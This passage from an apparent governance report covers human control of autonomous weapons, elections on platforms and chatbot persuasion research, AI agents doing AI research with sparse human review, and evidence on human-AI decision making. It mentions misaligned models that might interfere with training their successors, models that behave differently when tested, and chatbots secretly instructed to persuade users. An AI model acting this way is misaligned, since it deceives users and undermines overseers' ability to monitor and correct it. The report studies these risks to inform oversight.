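The argument from dignity would apply even if responsibility were clear. An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST says that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". On this view, whoever kills someone should at least recognise them as a person and be able to hold back. But an artillery crew may never see the people it kills, and a landmine can't recognise anybody. Some supporters accept that their argument condemns mines too. Artillery is harder to reconcile with the argument,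 unless deciding to shell a position counts as enough human attention to the people in it.

Civilians might also prefer an accurate machine to a careless soldier. The dignity argument is most useful for distinguishing between targets, because it gives no reason to object to a drone that destroys an empty tank. The drone maker could therefore accept the army's order for a drone that searches for tanks but refuse to build one that searches for people. Tanks with crews inside would still be a difficult case, because destroying them can kill people.

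### Whether machines would obey the laws of war better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself, and it doesn't act out of fear or revenge. Arkin cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect.

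Arkin also mentioned the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's computer showed the aircraft climbing, but under stress the crew believed it was descending to attack. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgement, but its title describes a mistake made by people. The article begins with a US Army Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan, when exhaustion alone could impair anyone's judgement.

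Human error is a good reason to look for help from machines, but it doesn't show that machines make fewer errors. An autonomous weapon would have to distinguish someone surrendering from someone reaching for a gun, and a farmer carrying a rifle from a fighter. AI recognises objects far better than it did in 2010, but a board would still need error rates from realistic trials against an enemy trying to deceive the system, and armies seldom publish such figures. A robot wouldn't act out of anger, but it would also carry out an unlawful instruction just as it would a lawful one.

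Arkin's argument better supports letting software stop a shot than letting it fire one. The drone's software could block an attack on any building on a list of schools and hospitals, even if the operator ordered the attack. California's health insurance law similarly lets software approve care but not refuse it. The drone's safeguard would depend on an up-to-date list, and an enemy could exploit it by hiding weapons in a school, so the army would probably want a senior officer to be able to override the safeguard.

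### When nobody has time to decide

A missile that appears over the horizon 24 kilometres from a warship, flying at 800 metres a second, will hit in 30 seconds. If the ship has to fire at least 10 seconds before impact, the crew has 20 seconds to notice the missile, check what it is and decide whether to fire. If four missiles arrive together, the crew has five seconds for each. Navies therefore use defences such as the Phalanx gun, which can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles automatically.

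If a person had to approve each shot, the ship might not stop an incoming missile in time and could sink. People can still set the rules for firing by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode, which part of the sky it covers and what counts as a missile. They can also watch the system and switch it off. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks from needing special approval by senior officials, as long as they target objects rather than people.

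A very short human review can also fail. In March 2003, an American Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border as an incoming missile. According to the British military inquiry, the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They shot down the jet, killing both crew members. Better identification signals and a narrower definition of a hostile missile would probably have protected the crew better than another operator.

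Automatic missile defence is easier to justify than most autonomous weapons for reasons besides speed. It shoots at objects that are already attacking, usually in a limited area and for a limited time. These conditions may not hold for the drone maker's order. The army wants the drone to search for tanks by itself because jamming has cut off the operator, not because a tank is about to destroy the drone. Unlike a ship under missile attack, the drone can withdraw by flying home when the link fails.

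## Influence on elections

Staff at a company that runs a social network or a chatbot can change what voters see until the polls close, because the company keeps control of the system. The maker of an armed drone, by contrast, usually has no say in how an army uses it.

### Five decisions that can move votes

Suppose a company runs a social network with a built-in chatbot, and one of the countries it serves has an election in ten days. The company could affect the result in at least five ways.

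| Decision | Can a person decide each case? | What people can settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| How the chatbot answers political questions | No, there are too many conversations | Its instructions, its training and the tests it must pass |
| How the feed ranks political posts | Not normally, though an engineer can promote or bury a single account | What the ranking rewards, and who may make exceptions |
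| Which political advertisements run, and who sees them | Staff can review advertisements, but software picks the viewers | Whether to sell them, and what data advertisers may use |
| Whether to suspend a candidate's account | Yes, because such cases are rare | The grounds, the penalties and the appeal |
| What the company itself spends on politics | Yes | A spending limit, which in Britain the shareholders must approve |

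In the first two rows, people can realistically decide only the rule, but a single change to the rule can reach every user within minutes. Exceptions to the rule matter too. In February 2023, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the reach of posts by its owner, Elon Musk, after one of his posts drew fewer views than one by President Biden.

Chatbots are the newest of these influences. Just before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. The EU's AI Act classifies systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but that probably doesn't cover general chatbots built for other purposes.

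### How persuasive a chatbot can be

Two large studies appeared on 4 December 2025. One of them, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned side. Participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

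Models told just to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, about 40% of the original shift remained.

The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and rated 81% of them accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system designed for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

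The false claims themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model pressed for more facts may run out of accurate ones. A company could therefore spread falsehoods unintentionally by rewarding its chatbot for being convincing.

In the other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. Bailey and Torres, in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025), report that about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In Canada (1,530 participants) and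 Poland (2,118), the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. In all three countries, the models supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia. This is awkward for a company that wants to be neutral, because the same instruction produced less accurate claims for one side than for the other.

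Later experiments compared chatbots with human campaigners. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested arguments for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, but the advantage disappeared when the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

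Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by an average of 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Most of the effect came from people who already supported the cause. A chatbot might therefore affect an election more by getting a candidate's supporters to vote than by converting opponents, although voting takes more effort than signing a petition.

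### What happens in ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it for their own everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

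| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Shift on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |

The one-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero, though the effect on the three-question scale was just detectable. The chatbot had few chances to raise the subject. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it.

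These results make secret manipulation of a general chatbot look less dangerous than the earlier experiments suggested. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also change its training. Even small effects can matter in a close election. If a third of voters used the chatbot and it changed each one's support by one point, average support across the electorate would change by a third of a point.

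Voters who ask for advice are more exposed. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a week would receive 10,000 requests for a recommendation. Directors should therefore look especially closely at the rule for answering people who ask how they should vote.

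### Political advertisements in Europe

An EU regulation on political advertising took full effect on 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a clear label and show who paid for them, what they cost and whether the advertiser targeted particular people, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Online advertisers can use personal data to target people only if those people provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to this use. They may not use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, to profile people. Sponsors from outside the EU can't buy advertisements about a vote in the three months before it.

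The law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) notes that the definition of political advertising is broad. It can cover a campaign about a proposed law as well as one for a candidate, so a charity's advertisement about a climate bill might count.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop running political advertisements in the EU before new rules on them took effect, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both complained that the rules were legally uncertain and too difficult to meet. A company can decide a great deal with a single policy like this. If it accepts no political advertisements, no manager has to choose between two parties' advertisements, and no party can buy more exposure than its rivals.

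But a ban hurts newcomers more than well-known politicians, because a politician with two million followers needs advertisements less than one with two thousand. Someone also has to decide which advertisements are political. Software can sort most of them, but if it blocks the charity's advertisement ten days before a vote, the charity needs an appeal that ends before polling day. The directors should approve the ban and the definition of a political advertisement, and staff should hear the appeals.

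### Donations that shareholders must approve

Under section 366 of Britain's Companies Act 2006, reproduced in *Part 14 Control of political donations and expenditure*, directors cannot have a company donate to a party or independent candidate, or spend money on political campaigning, unless its members (in an ordinary company, the shareholders) authorise it by resolution. If the company is a subsidiary, its parent company's shareholders may also have to approve.

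Donations totalling up to £5,000 across the group in twelve months are exempt. The Company Law Club's *Political donations SIs* explains that a separate order exempts news companies' political coverage. A newspaper therefore doesn't need a shareholder vote to endorse a party. The Chartered Governance Institute warns that the rules may cover spending that is not obviously political, so companies that never donate to parties may still ask for approval as a precaution.

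Shareholders authorise types of political spending, up to a maximum sum and for up to four years, but their resolution may not name a particular donation. The directors then choose who gets the money, and they can be personally liable for repaying unauthorised spending. Moonpig's directors reserve the policy on political donations for themselves, but they still need their shareholders' permission for all but small donations.

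Requiring shareholders to approve political donations is meant to stop directors from spending the owners' money on their own political preferences. This protects investors more than voters. A founder who holds most of the shareholder votes can approve a donation alone.

The law also covers political donations better than other ways companies can influence elections. A British social network would need a shareholder resolution to give a party £6,000, but it could probably change how its feed ranks that party's posts without one, even though the change could help the party far more. Directors could partly close this gap by requiring their own approval for any change meant to alter the reach of political posts.

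### Suspending an account

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. In May, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its decisions, agreed that the suspension was justified but objected that Facebook's published rules did not provide for an indefinite penalty. Facebook changed the penalty to two years and restored the account in early 2023.

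Meta now has two ways to close an account permanently. It can give an account a strike for each serious breach of the rules, and it disables the account if it gets too many. Strikes expire after a year. Staff can also close an account after a single breach if it is bad enough, such as a credible threat to kill someone.

In 2025 Meta used the second route to close an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. The account holder was not a candidate or public figure, but had attacked prominent politicians and a female journalist. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes what happened:

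1. Meta restricted the account ten times, but only by stopping it from broadcasting live.
2. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. They had the account reviewed, and Meta removed a sexual insult against her.
3. After a second internal complaint, reviewers found two posts showing her face with a bullseye over it. Meta closed the account permanently, although it had not yet reached the limit for strikes.
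4. Meta referred its decision to the Oversight Board, which upheld it in June 2026. This was the first permanent ban the Board had reviewed.

The account would have stayed open longer under the strike count alone. But human review worked only because the journalist knew people at the company. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for not acting on the threats sooner, and for giving reviewers criteria so vague that two of them could reach different results on the same facts. It also wanted a penalty between a ban on live broadcasts and permanent closure. Meta's public rules also contradicted each other, with one page setting a 30-day restriction at five strikes and another at ten.

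The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case. Many came from people who said that Meta had closed their accounts automatically and that no person had reviewed their appeals. The Board can't hear those users' complaints, because under its current charter only Meta can bring it a case about a closed account.

If a company suspends a candidate's account for 30 days when a vote is ten days away, the candidate cannot use it again until after the vote. The company may still have to suspend the account if someone is in danger. Otherwise, it could remove the offending post and have a person check the candidate's new posts before they appear. Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear any appeal within a day, because winning an appeal after the vote does little to help the candidate.

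### Whether executives should have this power

The case against human control is stronger here than for loans or dismissals. If a few executives, or one owner, decide which candidates to suspend and which posts to promote, they gain political power nobody elected them to hold. They also have a stake in the result, since the winner may regulate the company or buy its products.

Politicians can also pressure executives. Tech Policy Press reports that the right accuses AI companies of building models biased against conservatives, and that Trump threatened Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, with jail after Zuckerberg helped to fund election administration in 2020. A frightened executive might favour whoever looks likely to win. Threats wouldn't change how software applies a rule published months earlier, and both candidates can read the rule before the campaign begins.

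Better technology could make this concentration of power worse. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their study of expert persuaders that if both sides in a campaign rely on the same AI, its supplier gains power by deciding which positions the AI will argue for.

This is a good reason to limit executives' discretion over individual candidates, but automating the rule doesn't remove their power, because somebody still has to write it. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. The software applied the same instructions to everybody, but the instructions were faulty. Grok's claims were easy to spot, but the effects of a subtler change might not have been.

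After the Grok episode, xAI began publishing its chatbot's instructions, which partly addresses the problem. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets a standard of treating opposing views with equal depth and quality of analysis, and describes an automated test of whether models meet it. Anthropic released the test for others to use, which matters because a company has an obvious interest in passing its own test. But a chatbot can give equally long and polite answers about two candidates while making more mistakes in favour of one of them. A useful test would therefore check accuracy as well as tone.

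Outside reviewers can look for changes that a company hasn't published. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits that put the same questions to a chatbot repeatedly and watch for more political answers. Their figures suggest this could work. If a hidden instruction affects 3.4% of ordinary conversations, an auditor who runs 100 of them has about a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. Recognising it is harder, because a single remark about basic income looks innocent. The auditor would need to compare the answers with ones from before the change, and could still miss an instruction that applied only to certain users.

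The third safeguard is a log of late changes. The company could freeze its political rules, including the chatbot's instructions and the feed's ranking, 30 days before a vote. It would still need exceptions, for example to correct a wrong polling date or stop a threat. For each exception, the log would record what changed, when, who asked for it, who approved it and which candidates it affected. Two people should have to approve each exception, at least one of them from outside the team that deals with governments. An outside reviewer should see the entry the same day, and the company could wait until after the vote to publish it if publishing it earlier would help people evade the rule.

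An owner who controls the company could still order a change, but the request would be logged under the owner's name, and an outsider would read that request before polling day.

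## Training, release and shutdown decisions at AI companies

Some of an AI developer's decisions, such as releasing a dangerous model, are harder to reverse than a bad change to a chatbot's instructions, which a company can undo within minutes. AI agents now do much of the research that produces each new model, so developers must choose which research decisions to reserve for people. An agent with too much authority could shape its own successor in ways that harm people outside the company.

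### How much of the research AI already does

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, examine three tasks that developers can hand over to AI agents: doing research, reviewing it and making decisions about it. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Apollo has a commercial interest in the subject because it is building products to monitor AI agents, as it announced in January (Apollo Research, 2026), but the paper's main figures come from the AI developers.

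Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. Claude also led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that agents complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results, so the 26% isn't Claude's share of Anthropic's decisions. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues nevertheless take the figure to mean that companies are increasingly handing over decisions on safety and deployment. Later they write that companies have delegated decisions less than the other two kinds of work. Senior people, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still make go/no-go decisions.

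People review very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that those 50 make up at most 0.0001% of all activity on the company's most-used internal platform. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of the coding agents' work went to a person for review. Nobody could read tens of millions of records a week, and most are probably routine, so these low shares aren't negligent in themselves. But reviewers see only what the software sends them, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively test its human review step.

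Agents are also getting better at choosing what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety project in which nine agents received a problem, proposed hypotheses and ran their own experiments. The agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23%, though the agents worked about ten times as many hours. In a separate test at difficult points in real research, Claude matched the human's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

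Outsiders have trouble checking how much AI is speeding up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the speedup to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

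### Which decisions to reserve

Pistillo and colleagues suggest a list of decisions that developers could reserve for people. The table groups these decisions and adds the main risk of getting each one wrong.

| Decision | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|
| Start a costly training run or scale up an experiment | Produce a model the company isn't ready to control |
| Build on a particular checkpoint, a saved version of a model | Pass a hidden flaw on to later models |
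| Deploy a model inside the company | Give a flawed model access to the company's research |
| Release a model to the public | Expose people to the flaw, or to misuse |
| Weaken the oversight of agents | Make later mistakes harder to notice |
| Approve, delay or pause work after a risk assessment | Let dangerous work continue |
| Retire or replace a model | Cut off customers who depend on it |

Some of these decisions are much easier to reverse than others. A company can usually bring back a retired model if it has kept a copy. It can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published a model for anyone to download, it can't retrieve the copies people have downloaded. A board short of time should therefore review a decision to publish a model more closely than a decision to retire one.

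Deployment inside the company is the easiest decision to overlook, because it resembles giving staff a new tool. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most severe risks may arise at this stage, often long before a public release. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might interfere with the training of its successor. If a board reserves only decisions about public release, the model could already have done this before the directors consider it.

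Directors can limit how much computing power AI agents may use without a person's approval, since the board can't approve every experiment itself. Companies already limit managers' spending in a similar way. The limit should apply to agents jointly as well as individually. Otherwise, a hundred agents could each run a small part of an experiment that would have needed approval as a whole.

Shutdowns need different treatment, because it would be safer to let software suspend the work at once and have a person decide whether to restart it, as with the bank's account freezes. Pistillo and colleagues include shutting down agents and training runs among the decisions a company might reserve for people. They also describe an incident at OpenAI in which software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run did not stop for another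 2.5 hours.

Automatic suspensions also carry a risk, since a faulty monitor could keep interrupting useful safety research. Pistillo and colleagues regard automatic intervention as a further transfer of control to AI, and want companies to report separately on the cases it resolves without a person. A company could allow automatic suspensions but require someone to review each one within an hour.

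### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The group also advises whether the remaining risk is low enough to deploy the model, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The board committee can delay a launch over safety concerns, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*.

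This appears to put the directors on the loop rather than in it, since a launch the leadership has approved can go ahead unless the directors step in. They can use that power only if they hear about a problem in time. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a summary of press reports. The committee should know who now prepares the evidence it sees and whether those people also have launch deadlines.

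Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned stock market listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief the trust regularly.

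These powers don't include a vote on particular releases. The trustees could replace directors who had approved a reckless release, but that would probably take too long to stop it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The directors have some legal room to put safety ahead of revenue because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. They must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

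Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council reviewed and approved the company's response when a model reached a warning threshold for dangerous capabilities. Such councils can draw on more expertise than most boards, but their members work for the company that wants to release the model.

### What the companies have promised

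None of the three developers has published a full list of decisions that it will keep with people however capable its agents become. Anthropic came closest in a November 2026 amendment to its registration statement, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues. The company was only considering whether to require "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of the research, and it did not name the decisions. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building their own successors. "Oversight" could mean that a person approves each new model or only that a person monitors the process.

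The existing commitments are mostly about safeguards. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model with dangerous capabilities rated "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. These rules limit what the leadership may approve, but somebody still has to judge what counts as sufficient.

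Companies can also rewrite their own policies. Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that Anthropic will not slow down by itself and wants the whole industry to slow down together.

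Lawmakers have concentrated on disclosure and emergency powers. California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require such frameworks nationally and give the commerce secretary emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the homeland security secretary. A bill from Representative George Whitesides would provide for monitoring of AI systems that improve themselves. In November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended requiring developers to report how much of their research is done by AI.

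Pistillo and colleagues object that current laws and proposals mostly don't require specific information about delegation to agents. They want developers to disclose which go/no-go decisions they reserve for people, how they prevent rubber-stamping, and every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. A board could publish all of this without waiting for a law. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessors. Those evaluators could check whether these disclosures matched what happened inside the company.

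### The human step as a bottleneck

As agents get faster, each remaining human step takes up a larger share of the total time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl's 1967 paper on computer processors. If *h* is the time people take, *a* is the time the other work originally took, and AI makes that work *s* times faster, the total is *h* + *a*/*s*. The total can't fall below *h*, however large *s* becomes.

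Suppose a company needs 100 days to develop a model, of which people spend 10 on reviews and approvals.

| Speed of the other work | Total time | Speed-up from removing the human steps |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 days | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 19 days | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 days | 12.1 times |

At first, removing people would save the company little time. By the last row of the table, people account for more than nine-tenths of the remaining time, and a manager under pressure from competitors has a strong reason to remove them. Pistillo and colleagues expect this to push companies towards handing even the go/no-go decisions to AI. They cite an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people. That figure probably overstates the delay, because a researcher can run several sessions at once and an idle session may not be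 delaying any work.

The bottleneck argument is strongest against frequent small approvals. If go/no-go decisions take only two of the ten human days, the company could automate the other eight and finish in 2.9 days. It would develop models about 34 times as fast as it originally did, with people still making the decisions that matter most. Those two days would still seem a disadvantage if a competitor had dropped them, which is one reason for a developer to want shared limits. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic favours a verifiable way to slow or pause development.

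### Approving work that people don't understand

Keeping those two days achieves little if the people using them can't follow the research. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's warning that people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". Anthropic has reported that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. The problem gets worse as agents move from running experiments to choosing them, because reviewers may no longer know what an experiment is for. Reviewers also tend to adopt what an agent proposes, as people did in an experiment with covertly steered agents.

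An executive doesn't need to understand every experiment to decide on a release, just as a hospital director can approve a new scanner without being able to build one. But the hospital has test results from people who didn't make the scanner, and an AI developer may not have an equivalent. AI agents now help to create the tests for new models and summarise the results, so the executive could be relying on one AI system's account of another. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Before approving a release, the company should therefore obtain some evidence from people who had no part in building the model, and delay the release if nobody can explain why it is safe.

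According to Kaplan, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that each developer adopt common limits on its models and promise not to cross the next one until it can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would depend partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so a developer relying on loss alone could make a model much more capable without reaching the limit.

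## When a human final say makes decisions better or worse

Companies that have people approve a machine's decisions usually hope the reviewers will catch its mistakes. This works only if the reviewers can tell its wrong decisions from its right ones. Reviewers who can't will approve bad decisions and overrule good ones.

### Experts and formulas

The car-loan experiment, in which software picked borrowers more profitably than underwriters did, fits a pattern psychologists have known since the 1950s. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with simple statistical rules on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In nearly all of them, the rules did at least as well as the experts. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour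 and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of the studies, though in roughly half there was little difference.

One reason is that people are inconsistent. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%. One underwriter might quote £7,250 and another £12,750 for the same customer, and at least one of those prices must be badly wrong. A formula can be wrong too, but it always gives the same answer for the same file. Caputo adds that a known fault in an algorithm may be easier to correct than a fault in a person's judgement.

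Caputo also points to research on bail, where a judge must predict what a defendant will do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated from New York City records that an algorithm could have cut released defendants' crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people.

These results concern repeated predictions that can be checked later. The evidence on more open-ended work is mixed. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published findings in social science. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than teams that left most of the work to it, but no better than teams without it. Models have improved quickly since the experiment, so the ranking may already be out of date.

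An unaided person may make more mistakes than a machine on routine predictions with a long record of results. But most boards want a person to review the machine's proposals rather than decide alone.

### Adding a person to a machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The table gives the average differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium.

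| People and AI together, compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people did better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI did better alone | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but where the AI was already better than the person, giving the person the final say made the results worse than the AI's own. For example, people in one experiment spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews, little better than guessing, while the AI spotted 73% and people who saw its answers spotted 69%. When the same researchers ran the experiment with photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

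Neither explanations of the AI's answer nor figures showing its confidence made a significant difference. This is a problem for companies that expect an explanation to make an employee an effective reviewer.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, most used artificial tasks, and their results varied widely. Adding a person did harm on tasks where the AI outperformed people, and there are probably more of those tasks now because AI has become much better. In nearly all the experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three divided the work between them beforehand, and their average result was positive (+0.22) but too uncertain to rely on.

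Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because their different mistakes tended to cancel out. But the researchers combined diagnoses that people and AI had reached separately. A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis first may adopt its mistake, leaving no independent diagnosis to offset it.

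### Automation bias in experts

Automation bias, the tendency to adopt a machine's mistakes, affects experienced people as well as novices. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists each assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

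A tool can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the software, probably because they looked less carefully where it had marked nothing.

People often don't notice this influence. The Transmitter describes another experiment, in which researchers gave estate agents and students property details with manipulated asking prices. The false prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but most of the agents said they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

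Practice doesn't necessarily teach people to disregard poor recommendations. In an experiment reported in The Parliament Magazine, people failed to learn this over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### Reviewers who could not filter out bias

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight stops discrimination. Human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, 1,411 in total according to the Commission, made hiring or lending decisions. Some got recommendations from an AI system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

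Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The choice of system made more difference than the reviewers did. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the team within the research centre that ran the study.

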